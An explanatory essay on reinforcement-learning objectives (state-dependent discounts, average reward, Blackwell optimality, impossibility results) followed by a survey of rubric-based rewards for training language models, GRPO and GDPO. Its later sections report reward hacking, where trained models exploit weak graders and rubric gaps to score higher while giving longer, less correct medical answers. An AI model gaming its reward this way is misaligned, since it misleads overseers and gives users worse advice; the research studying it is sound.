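### A discount that depends on what happens

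Pitis's 2019 argument against a fixed discount starts with an agent that walks forever along one of three paths on the side of a cliff. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

The following values for jumping reproduce Pitis's result. From the middle path, the best plan is worth 80 if started at once and 70 after one more step. From the high path, it is worth 70 at once and 60 after one more step. With a fixed γ, one more step must have a reward of 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path. When γ is 0.9, these rewards are −2 and −3, so staying forever is worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path. The model reverses their order whatever the value of γ, because the middle path always comes out 10 ahead.

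Separate discounts solve the problem. Each step on the middle path gets a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and each step on the high path gets a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. Staying on the high path is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying one step before jumping is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required. The discount of 0.5 could be read as an even chance of surviving each step on a pleasant but dangerous path. Actual danger would belong in the transition probabilities, but if the path is safe and the agent simply has these preferences, only the discount can represent them.

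Pitis derives this state- and action-dependent discount from seven axioms, including the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, which requires today's preferences about tomorrow's plans to match tomorrow's preferences. Strotz found that consistent planning requires a constant discount rate when the weight depends only on delay. Pitis's result is compatible with this because it lets the weight also depend on states and actions.

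Bowling and colleagues also let the discount vary, but never above 1. Pitis allows a factor above 1 for some actions, provided that the effect of the future still shrinks to nothing in the long run. A factor above 1 can't be a survival probability. The usual objection is that repeating such an action forever would make the values grow without limit. Pitis replies that some actions can't be repeated, just as a chess player can't make the same opening pawn move twice.

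A fixed γ can still produce the right behaviour. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs a reward under which the truly best policy is optimal and has the right value. The rewards of −2 and −3 on the cliff come from this construction, so an agent that plans perfectly would jump down as it should. But an agent that could only choose between the middle and high paths would choose the wrong one. This is a serious drawback when a learning program is unlikely to find the best policy.

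Researchers are still developing learning methods with more flexible discounts. *AdaGamma* (2026) concerns discounts that depend on the state, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines general discounting with attitudes to risk.

### Aims with different time preferences

Vamplew and colleagues' example of pain and hunger suggested that different aims may need different discounts. In 2023 Pitis showed what goes wrong when an agent combines such aims. In the example, a person either works or plays each day. Playing earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. The person values a plan by adding its discounted totals for play and work.

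| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, so playing one more day looks best again. Someone who recalculates every day plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

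No Markov reward on the original states can rank the best plan above all others, because there is only one state and some policy that always takes the same action is therefore at least as good as any other. Pitis proves a general version of this result. Suppose that each aim and the combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, that every aim matters, and that the combination is indifferent whenever every aim is. Then, by Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum of the aims' values. After one step, the future value of play is multiplied by 0.5 and that of work by 0.9. A single discount on their sum would have to equal both numbers, so the conditions can hold together only if all the aims have the same discount.

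The relative weight of the aims shifts towards work by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each day. After five days the shift is 1.8⁵, or about 19, and after ten days it is about 357. A weighted sum with fixed weights would keep the ratio at 1.

Pitis's remedy is to add one number per aim to the state and update it at every step. If the combined discount is 0.9, the number for work stays at 1 and the number for play is multiplied by 5/9 each day. Playing then earns 0.5 on the first day and 0.28 on the second, against 0.3 for working on either day. The agent plays once and works from then on, as planned. This adds far less to the state than the whole history would, though Pitis leaves open how to choose the combined discount in general.

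The remedy makes the plan consistent by following only the first day's preferences. The person never plays again, even though on every later day they would like to. This is more troubling if the later preferences are those of other people, such as future owners of the shop or future patients of the hospital.

Pitis therefore suggests giving up a little consistency. To the first day's planner, playing once and then working for 30 days is worth more than working for ever, whatever happens afterwards. Resetting the extra numbers every 30 days or so would let each new planner play once, but Pitis prefers to let the influence of earlier preferences fade gradually. In an example where the person's taste shifts over ten steps towards occasional play, keeping 90% of the old weights at each step gives the first planner 3.105 out of a possible 3.2. The person plays once, works for 14 days and then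 plays every tenth day.

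## Average reward and other measures of long-run satisfaction

An owner who sees no reason to favour earlier enquiries could drop the discount and compare policies by their average reward,

lim (1/n) × E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁], as n grows without limit

One can also calculate it from how often the agent is in each state. A stationary distribution d assigns a probability to each state in such a way that, if this week's state has these probabilities, next week's state has them too:

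d(s′) = Σ d(s) P(s′ | s, π(s))

If the owner campaigns when little known and coasts when well known, the shop is equally likely to be in either state next week, whatever its state now. Each state therefore has probability ½ under d, and the rewards weighted by d sum to ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 dozen enquiries a week.

### Policies that discounting leaves unranked

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that agents with endless tasks should maximise average reward instead of discounted reward. They object to discounting and not to the use of a single number, which Sutton, a co-author, has defended elsewhere.

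An optimal policy is usually defined as one whose discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. This definition only partly orders the policies, because one policy can be better than another from some states and worse from others. If the agent can represent every policy, one of them will still be best from every state. But most realistic problems have too many states for a table of actions. Programs instead compute their actions from a limited set of adjustable parameters, which is called function approximation, and can represent only some policies. There may be no policy among these that is best from every state.

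For example, suppose γ is 0.75 and a simple program doesn't record whether the shop is well known, so it must always coast or always campaign.

| Policy | Value if little known | Value if well known | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coast | 4 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Always campaign | 4.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Campaign only when little known | 6 | 10 | 2 |

The policy in the last row is best from both states, but this program can't represent it. Always campaigning is better for a little-known shop and always coasting for a well-known one, so neither policy meets the definition.

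A designer can get a single number for each policy by averaging its values over the states with some set of weights. Naik and colleagues consider using d as the weights. If the state has the probabilities d now, it has them in every later week too, so the expected reward is the average reward r̄ every week, and

Σ d(s) V(s) = r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

In the table, a shop that always coasts ends up permanently little known and gets 4, which is 1/0.25. One that always campaigns ends up well known and gets 8, which is 2/0.25. Changing γ multiplies all these numbers by the same factor, so the ranking matches the ranking by average reward for any γ.

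### One now or two later

It would be easy to conclude that any program that maximises discounted reward also maximises average reward. Naik and colleagues show that this is wrong with an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns 1 at once, and going right, which earns 2 after five steps. Suppose that either choice takes the agent round a loop of five steps, and that the 2 comes on the fifth. At the moment of choice, the values are

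Left: 1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + … = 1/(1 − γ⁵)

Right: 2γ⁴ + 2γ⁹ + 2γ¹⁴ + … = 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

Going right is better when 2γ⁴ > 1, or γ above about 0.84. (With five full steps of delay before the reward, the threshold would be 0.87.) The average reward is 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right, so right is twice as good in the long run.

With γ = 0.5, a program that compares the two values at the moment of choice goes left, because the value is 1.03 for left and 0.13 for right. Weighting the values by d favors right, by 0.8 to 0.4. The weighted figure for right is higher because it includes the steps just before the reward, when the value is high but the agent has no choice to make. Common learning methods compare actions at one state at a time, so for them γ changes which policy is best.

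### How close to 1 is close enough

Raising γ would solve the problem in this example. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all γ sufficiently close to 1. There are only finitely many policies that always take the same action in a given state, and the value of each policy in a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two such policies can therefore cross only finitely many times unless they are always equal, so above some γ the ranking no longer changes. A policy that is best for every γ above that point is called Blackwell optimal, and it also has the highest possible average reward.

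How high γ must be depends on the environment. As γ rises, the best policy stops changing at ½ for the shop and at 0.84 for the five-step loops. With 50-step loops, γ would have to exceed 0.986, and with 500-step loops, 0.9986. A program that has never waited 500 steps for a reward can't determine that it needs such a high value. Naik and colleagues add that most methods for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1, so choosing a very high γ to be safe isn't practical.

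Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trained a program to find its way around a grid. They found that setting the discount factor γ below about 0.83 led to worse policies, while higher values slowed learning.

Trying a few values of γ until the best action stops changing isn't reliable. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give an example in which one action is worth 1 for every γ and another is worth 6γ − 8γ². The first is better when γ is below ¼, the second between ¼ and ½, and the first again above ½. They prove that the best action can switch like this any number of times.

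They also give a formula for a value of γ that is always high enough, based on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. For the shop it gives about 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, an effective horizon of roughly a trillion years, although any γ above ½ would be enough. The formula is useful in theory because it shows that a planner with a complete model, which a learning program doesn't have, can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time.

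### What the average ignores

Average reward needs no discount factor, but it gives no weight to any finite stretch of time. If a little-known shop coasts for 1,000 weeks before it starts to campaign, it ends up 1,000 dozen enquiries behind, yet its long-run average reward is still 2.

Policies that never change their rule can also waste time without lowering their average. Suppose the owner always campaigns when the shop is well known, but campaigns with a probability of one in a million each week when it isn't. The shop will take about two million weeks, or 38,000 years, to become well known, yet the average reward is 2. If the probability were zero, the average would be 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that such jumps in the average can make programs that improve a policy by small adjustments fail.

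The average can also depend on where the agent starts. An owner who inherits an exhausted mailing list can never average more than 1 dozen enquiries a month from it, while an owner with a fresh list can average 2 dozen. A program that learns by trial and error might exhaust the list while exploring, and could never undo it. Many average-reward methods therefore assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that for any two states, some policy can get the agent from one to the other. Others assume that every policy settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that checking whether an MDP meets this second assumption is NP-hard, even for someone who knows the whole model.

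The limit in the definition doesn't always exist, as *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) notes. If a shop earns 1 for one week, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, and so on, its running average swings between about ⅓ and ⅔ forever. The limit always exists in a finite MDP if the policy depends only on the current state.

### Breaking the ties

One can break ties between policies with the same average by comparing their bias, the expected total of each reward minus the average:

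h(s) = lim E[(r₀ − r̄) + (r₁ − r̄) + … + (rₙ₋₁ − r̄)]

Suppose the shop starts out little known. If it campaigns only when little known, it expects 0 in the first week and 2 in every later week, so its bias is −2. If it always campaigns, it expects 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. These fall short of 2 by 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, so the bias is −4. The first policy brings in two dozen more enquiries in total, although both policies have an average reward of 2.

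An overtaking criterion compares policies by their running totals of reward and prefers one whose total eventually stays ahead. Bowling and colleagues use a rule of this kind and prove that a policy's total eventually stays ahead if the policy has a higher average reward, or the same average and a higher bias. Their theorem about rewards therefore covers both average reward and bias when the discount is 1.

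Some running totals never settle, though. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, compares these two streams:

- 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …
- c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

The first stream's lead is 2 − c after an odd number of steps and −c after an even number. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign, so neither stream overtakes the other for good. The average reward is 1 for both streams, however large c is. A middle way is to average the lead over time, which gives 1 − c, so the first stream is better when c is below 1. Jonsson calls this the average overtaking criterion.

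Jonsson supports average overtaking with five conditions on preferences. A gain in any one period must make a stream better, and swapping the rewards of two periods must not matter. If one stream is ahead of another whenever both are cut off at a late enough date, it must be at least as good. Putting the same reward in front of two streams must not change their ranking, and neither must adding the same stream to both. Jonsson proves that in a finite MDP, among policies that depend only on the current state, any policy that is best under such a preference is also best under average overtaking.

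Blackwell optimality differs slightly from average overtaking because it ranks an enquiry this week above the same enquiry next week when everything else is equal. Average overtaking ranks the two equally, so it suits an owner who cares about every week equally.

Overtaking can even conflict with discounting at every γ close to 1, as *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) shows for agents trying to reach a target. Suppose one route has a 40% chance of success at each step, and another has a 50% chance at the first step and 35% at each later one. The second route takes less time on average, 2.43 steps against 2.5, so it has the higher discounted value when γ is close to 1. But from the fourth step onwards, the first route is more likely to have succeeded already, so it ranks higher under overtaking.

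### Equal weeks and a single number

Ranking policies by average reward and then by bias gives the average strict priority, as the surgeon gives safety priority over speed. In any finite MDP, maximizing discounted reward with a discount factor γ close enough to 1 yields a policy that is best by this ranking. But how close γ must be depends on the MDP, so no single γ works for all of them, just as no single penalty for fatal errors worked in every clinic.

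For infinite streams in general, no numerical measure can treat all periods equally and also rise whenever one period improves and none gets worse. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied continuous measures. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that the impossibility holds even without continuity.

Their proof starts with a list q₁, q₂, q₃, ... of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number x between 0 and 1, let u(x) be the stream with a reward of 1 in every week n for which qₙ is less than x, and 0 in the other weeks. Let v(x) be the same stream with one of its 0s changed to 1. The measure must give v(x) a higher number than u(x), which leaves a gap between the two numbers. If y is greater than x, u(y) has a reward of 1 in every week that u(x) does, and in infinitely many others. Moving v(x)'s extra reward to one of those other weeks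 doesn't change its number, so u(y) must score higher than v(x). The gaps for different values of x therefore never overlap, and each contains a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions between 0 and 1, so no such measure exists.

*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends the result by proving that no numerical measure agrees with the overtaking criterion.

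| Criterion | Weights all periods equally | Counts a gain in a single period | Ranks all policies in a finite MDP that depend only on the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward from a given start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average reward from a given start | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overtaking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average overtaking | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a given start |

The impossibility results are a problem for anyone who wants to rank all possible futures of a society. They matter less to the shop owner, whose policies produce only a small subset of the possible streams.

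### The case for discounting

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper is too strong. If the designer specifies a starting state, or a probability for each possible one, every policy has a single expected discounted reward, and policies can be ranked by it. Subramani and colleagues define discounted objectives this way. If the shop is little known when the simple program takes over, the expected discounted reward is 4.8 for always campaigning and 4 for always coasting.

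Naik and colleagues considered this option and rejected it because it gives too much importance to the start of an endless task, whose starting states the agent may never see again. This is a good objection for a data centre that has been running for years, but a much weaker one for a shop that opens today and has to pay the rent, because the shop's first few months matter more.

Discounting also makes planning simpler. A planner can start with any guesses for the values and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For the shop with γ = 0.9, starting with guesses of zero gives a largest error of 22, which falls to about 0.1 after 50 rounds. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that this guarantee does not hold without a discount, and that discounted methods need no assumptions about which states the agent can return to.

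### Learning without restarts

Learning programs for average reward typically estimate the average and the relative values of the states together, as *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. After each step, a simple version calculates the error

r − r̄ + h(s′) − h(s)

and adjusts its estimates slightly to reduce it. For a shop that campaigns only when little known, the right estimates are r̄ = 2 and relative values of −2 for little known and 2 for well known. A successful campaign then gives an error of 0 − 2 + 2 + 2 = 2 and a failed one gives −2. Each happens half the time, so the errors cancel and the estimates stay where they are on average.

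*Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) proves that one such method converges to correct solutions with probability 1, even when actions take different amounts of time. The proof covers weakly communicating problems, which may include states that the agent eventually leaves for good no matter what it does.

When actions take different amounts of time, the ordinary mean of their reward rates can differ from the long-run rate. If one campaign brings in 2 dozen enquiries in a week and another brings in 2 dozen in four weeks, the rates are 2 and 0.5 dozen a week, and their ordinary mean is 1.25. But the shop got 4 dozen in five weeks, or 0.8 dozen a week, which is the harmonic mean of the two rates. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) presents a learning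 method for such problems.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, apply average reward to goals written as logical statements about an endless history. They cover statements that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as "from some point on, the ward is always staffed". Average reward suits these goals well because a bad start affects neither the long-run average nor whether the goal is met.

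The researchers' program tracks the goal with a reward machine. Combining a reward machine with a communicating environment can create states from which there is no way back, so they design machines that avoid this. In their tests, the program reliably learned the best policies in one continuous run, including on problems where earlier methods failed. When restarts were allowed, it took about as long to train as the methods that depend on restarts. The researchers also extend the method to strict priorities, so that an agent first makes the logical goal as likely as possible and then maximises an ordinary average reward.

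A compromise called reward centering keeps the discount but subtracts the estimated average from every reward. With γ = 0.99, the shop's values are 198 and 202, so a learner must estimate two large numbers accurately to detect the small difference between them. Subtracting the average of 2 from each week's reward changes the values to −2 and 2. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses centering to train simulated robots without restarting them at fixed times, though performance still declined on some tasks when γ was large.

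*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) addresses environments where the average reward can depend on where the agent starts. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), average-reward methods have improved considerably, but many basic questions about how much data they need are still open.

### Matching the criterion to the purpose

Average reward suits purposes that go on indefinitely and allow recovery from mistakes, such as keeping a ward staffed. Naik and colleagues mention routing internet traffic, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. An established shop could also use average reward for marketing, with bias to break ties. A new shop that may run out of money needs a criterion that counts the early weeks, such as discounted reward from its actual starting state.

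The plain average can't distinguish between policies for a purpose that ends. Once the doctor in the X-ray example closes the case, every later reward is zero, so the average is zero whatever the doctor did. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest modelling the repetition explicitly, so that closing one case leads to the next patient. The table shows the average reward per step for three policies, depending on whether calling in the next patient takes one step or no time.

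| What the doctor does | One step between patients | No time between patients |
|---|---|---|
| Refers only unclear X-rays | 3.82 | 5.65 |
| Refers every patient | 2.95 | 3.95 |
| Gives up on unclear X-rays | 3.72 | 5.68 |

An auditor could use these averages to detect unneeded referrals without choosing a γ, because a wasted step delays every later patient. But when the next patient is always ready, the best policy is to give up on anyone whose X-ray is unclear. A referral and the diagnosis that may follow take 1.8 steps on average and earn 9.6, or 5.33 a step, which is less than the doctor would earn by moving on. The auditor would then conclude that referring a patient with an unclear X-ray was not for treatment, although it was the only way for that patient to get a diagnosis.

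## Graded quality scores in the training of language models

Medical advice has no answer key, because many different answers can be good and most could be better. Developers who want to train a language model on such answers still need a number for each one. They often write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a second language model check each answer against it.

In MDP terms, the question is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the process ends after that action. There are no later rewards to discount and no earlier steps to remember. A reward function could therefore represent any ranking of answers that obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But choosing the function is difficult because a good answer has to be correct, safe, clear and short enough to read.

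### From criteria to a policy update

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. The training has five steps:

1. A stronger model reads the question and a reference answer, writes a rubric, and labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
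2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A grader model, GPT-4o-mini, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. A program adds up the weights of those criteria and divides by the sum of all the weights.
5. The training algorithm makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

The last step uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each of the 16 answers, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that answer.

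One question in the medical dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is harmful. The table scores two made-up answers using the weights Gunjal and colleagues used for each label. One answer omits the warning, and the other includes it but jumbles the calculation.

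| Criterion | Weight | Answer without the warning | Badly organised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns against correcting too fast | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Sets out the calculation step by step | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's own figures | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Interprets the blood test | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
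| Avoids the listed pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Both answers score 4.6/5.3, or 0.87, so the update treats them alike. But someone who reads the first answer sees a calculated need of 780 units and no reason to delay giving the rest.

Finer weights would break this tie but create others. The same rubric also has numerical weights, which the experiments didn't use: 5 for recommending the right dose, 4 for the warning, 3 for the steps and 2 for interpreting the blood test. With these weights, an answer that left out the dose would tie with one that left out the steps and the interpretation.

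### A sum or an overall judgement

Gunjal and colleagues compared the weighted sum with a simpler method, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating produced the best results. It improved on a rating without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench (5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors) and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. They found that fixed weights were easier to interpret but could be brittle.

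The importance labels seemed to matter little. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench questions, removing them raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. The HealthBench results warrant some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the trained models. A model that had learned to exploit this grader's mistakes would have done well in both training and evaluation.

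An overall rating is still a single number, so its success is no argument for keeping the criteria separate. It also reveals less about each criterion. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calculates that when a grader compares two answers by weighing K criteria equally and gives a single verdict, the verdict carries roughly 1/K² as much information about a particular criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone, or about a hundredth with ten criteria.

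### Higher scores and worse answers

A score can rise because the answers improve, the grader makes mistakes or the rubric has gaps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues set out to separate these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, then had a panel of three leading models from different companies check the answers against the same criteria.

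Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria on which the model had just started to earn credit. With the weak grader, the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of errors, a criterion required two things and the grader accepted an answer that had only one. Such errors come from the grader, and the stronger grader made far fewer of them.

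A stronger grader didn't remove the second problem. When the panel of three models used the rubric to compare medical answers from the trained model and the original model, it favoured the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it favoured the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

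Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics included too little about what to avoid. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained each model only once. It also leaves open whether the problem was the criteria or how they were added up.

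*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this by changing how the reward combines the criteria while keeping their wording fixed. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions three times with each kind of reward. They measured coverage (the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training) and appropriateness (the score on criteria written by doctors and not used in training). Another language model scored the answers.

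| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With training on the weighted sum, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Changing the weights or shortening the answers hardly helped, but changing how the scores were combined recovered between a third and two fifths of the drop.

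The researchers attribute the fall to each criterion earning the same credit however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether to call an ambulance, and it is much easier to write. They checked this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

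Every reward in the table, including those that did better than the weighted sum, gives each answer a single number. The experiment is therefore good evidence against weighted sums of these medical criteria, but not against scalar reward. The result also depends on the kind of task. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science but rose by 16.0 in writing.

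Grouping has limits as well. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric had one group, worth 2.6, for the safe dose, the warning and the pitfall, and another, worth 2.7, for everything else. The answer without the warning would lose 2.6 and the badly organised one 2.7. Neither could make up the loss with easy extras from the same group, but the missing warning would now lower the score slightly less than the bad organisation.

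Another remedy is to account for each criterion's difficulty. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does this with a statistical method used for exam questions. In its main test, the best version scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO, and the method also produced shorter answers. On two other models, it scored about the same as GRPO.

### Hidden weights

With several criteria, dividing by the standard deviation can erase how much better one answer is than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give the example of a group of two answers and two yes-or-no criteria. If one answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second answer meets both, so the update favours it no more strongly. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding rewards before normalising them makes trade-offs with the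 same total indistinguishable.

GDPO normalises each criterion separately and then adds the results. In a group of two, an answer that meets both criteria when the other meets neither gets 1.41 instead of 0.71. But if one answer lacks the warning and the other is badly organised, they still tie, because each gains 0.71 on one criterion and loses 0.71 on the other.

GDPO can break the tie in a larger group, though not necessarily in favour of the more important criterion. Here are four answers judged only on the warning and the organisation. The GDPO column omits a final rescaling that doesn't affect the order.

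| Warns? | Well organised? | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | −0.5 | −0.37 |
| Yes | No | −0.5 | −0.63 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 1.37 |
| No | Yes | −0.5 | −0.37 |

GDPO discourages the badly organised answer more than the ones without a warning, because only one answer in the group is badly organised, while two lack the warning. In effect, it weights each criterion by one divided by its standard deviation in the group, so the weights change from question to question. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) likewise describes GDPO as a form of implicit weighting.

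GDPO did better than GRPO in most of Liu and colleagues' tests. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, its average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In another test, they rewarded a model for solving maths problems and keeping its answers short. The model solved 29.4% of the problems in a hard competition with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had solved 29.8% before training, but more than nine in ten of its answers had been too long.

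Other developers have had less success with GDPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four variants, none of which beat the team's existing method of combining the rewards into one. Some runs crashed or learned nothing, and the team concluded that normalising the rewards separately had weakened the signal for correct answers. These conflicting results concern how well an algorithm learns. Neither set shows what a scalar reward can express, because both GRPO and GDPO reduce each answer to one number before the update.

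The grader can also introduce hidden weights. Some graders give a confidence score for whether an answer meets a criterion, instead of a yes or no. If meeting the criterion raises this score by an average of 30 points for organisation but only 10 for warnings, organisation counts three times as much, even when the two have equal official weights.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found that meeting some criteria raised the score much more, on average, than meeting others. Rescaling the scores to make these average differences equal made the rankings worse. On one dataset, the share of groups in which answers that met more criteria always ranked higher fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that when a grader barely separates good answers from bad ones, rescaling its scores also magnifies its random errors. Fan and colleagues got better results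 by limiting how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference in score between two answers.

### Putting some criteria first

Liu and colleagues found that giving brevity a smaller weight did not reliably make a model put correctness first when brevity was much easier to achieve. Reducing brevity's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often a seven-billion-parameter model wrote overlong answers to maths problems. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on the hard competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

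*EvoIdeator* (2026) uses an explicit order of priority to train a small model to write research proposals. A grader checks nine criteria. Five are primary, including whether the plan is feasible and whether its method could test the claim. The other four are secondary: layout, writing, innovation and length. If a proposal meets at least four of the primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the number it meets out of all nine.

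This formula can reverse the intended order. A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7, but a proposal that meets all nine criteria earns only 5. Giving 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one would avoid this, since the same proposals would earn 19 and 29. One number can therefore rank any two finished proposals strictly by priority. But like the surgeon's penalty for a fatal error, these points don't preserve the priority when the risk of failing a primary criterion is small enough, here below 20%.

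After one round of written feedback, 58% of the trained model's proposals had an adequate method, compared with 39% for the untrained model, and 35% dealt adequately with risks, compared with 19%. But only 18% kept to the length limits, compared with 33%. The researchers see this as the expected result of their priorities, but they did not train a model on a plain count of all nine criteria for comparison. The trained model's first drafts met on average about 1.5 of the five primary criteria, so the plain count probably determined the reward for most of them.

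### When raters disagree

Developers can also learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A program then finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices. If half the raters strongly prefer answer A and half strongly prefer answer B, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if no rater cared which was chosen.

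*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) proved what happens when a scalar reward is learned from comparisons that leave out something affecting people's choices, such as who the rater is. The reward ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose raters compare a short answer, an explained one and a padded one, and see every pair equally often. Sixty per cent of them rank the answers in that order, and the other 40% put the explained answer first, the padded one second and the short one last. The explained answer then gets the highest reward, because it wins 70% of its comparisons and the short one wins 60%, even though most raters prefer the short one.

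| Answer | Beats short | Beats explained | Beats padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explained | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learned reward gives the explained answer the highest score, although most raters prefer the short one. If the developer had left the padded answer out of the comparisons, the short answer would have won by 60% to 40%. The explained answer may still be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer didn't choose this compromise, and the result depends on which other answers happened to be in the data.

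When groups of raters disagree, a single ranking has to go against one group's preferences, even though a reward function might be able to represent each group's preferences separately. Unlike careless grading or poor normalisation, this problem would remain even if everything else in the training worked perfectly. If users say whether they want a short answer, the developer can include that in the state, and one reward function can then serve both groups. When the data don't record such differences, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer, where a wide range indicates possible disagreement.

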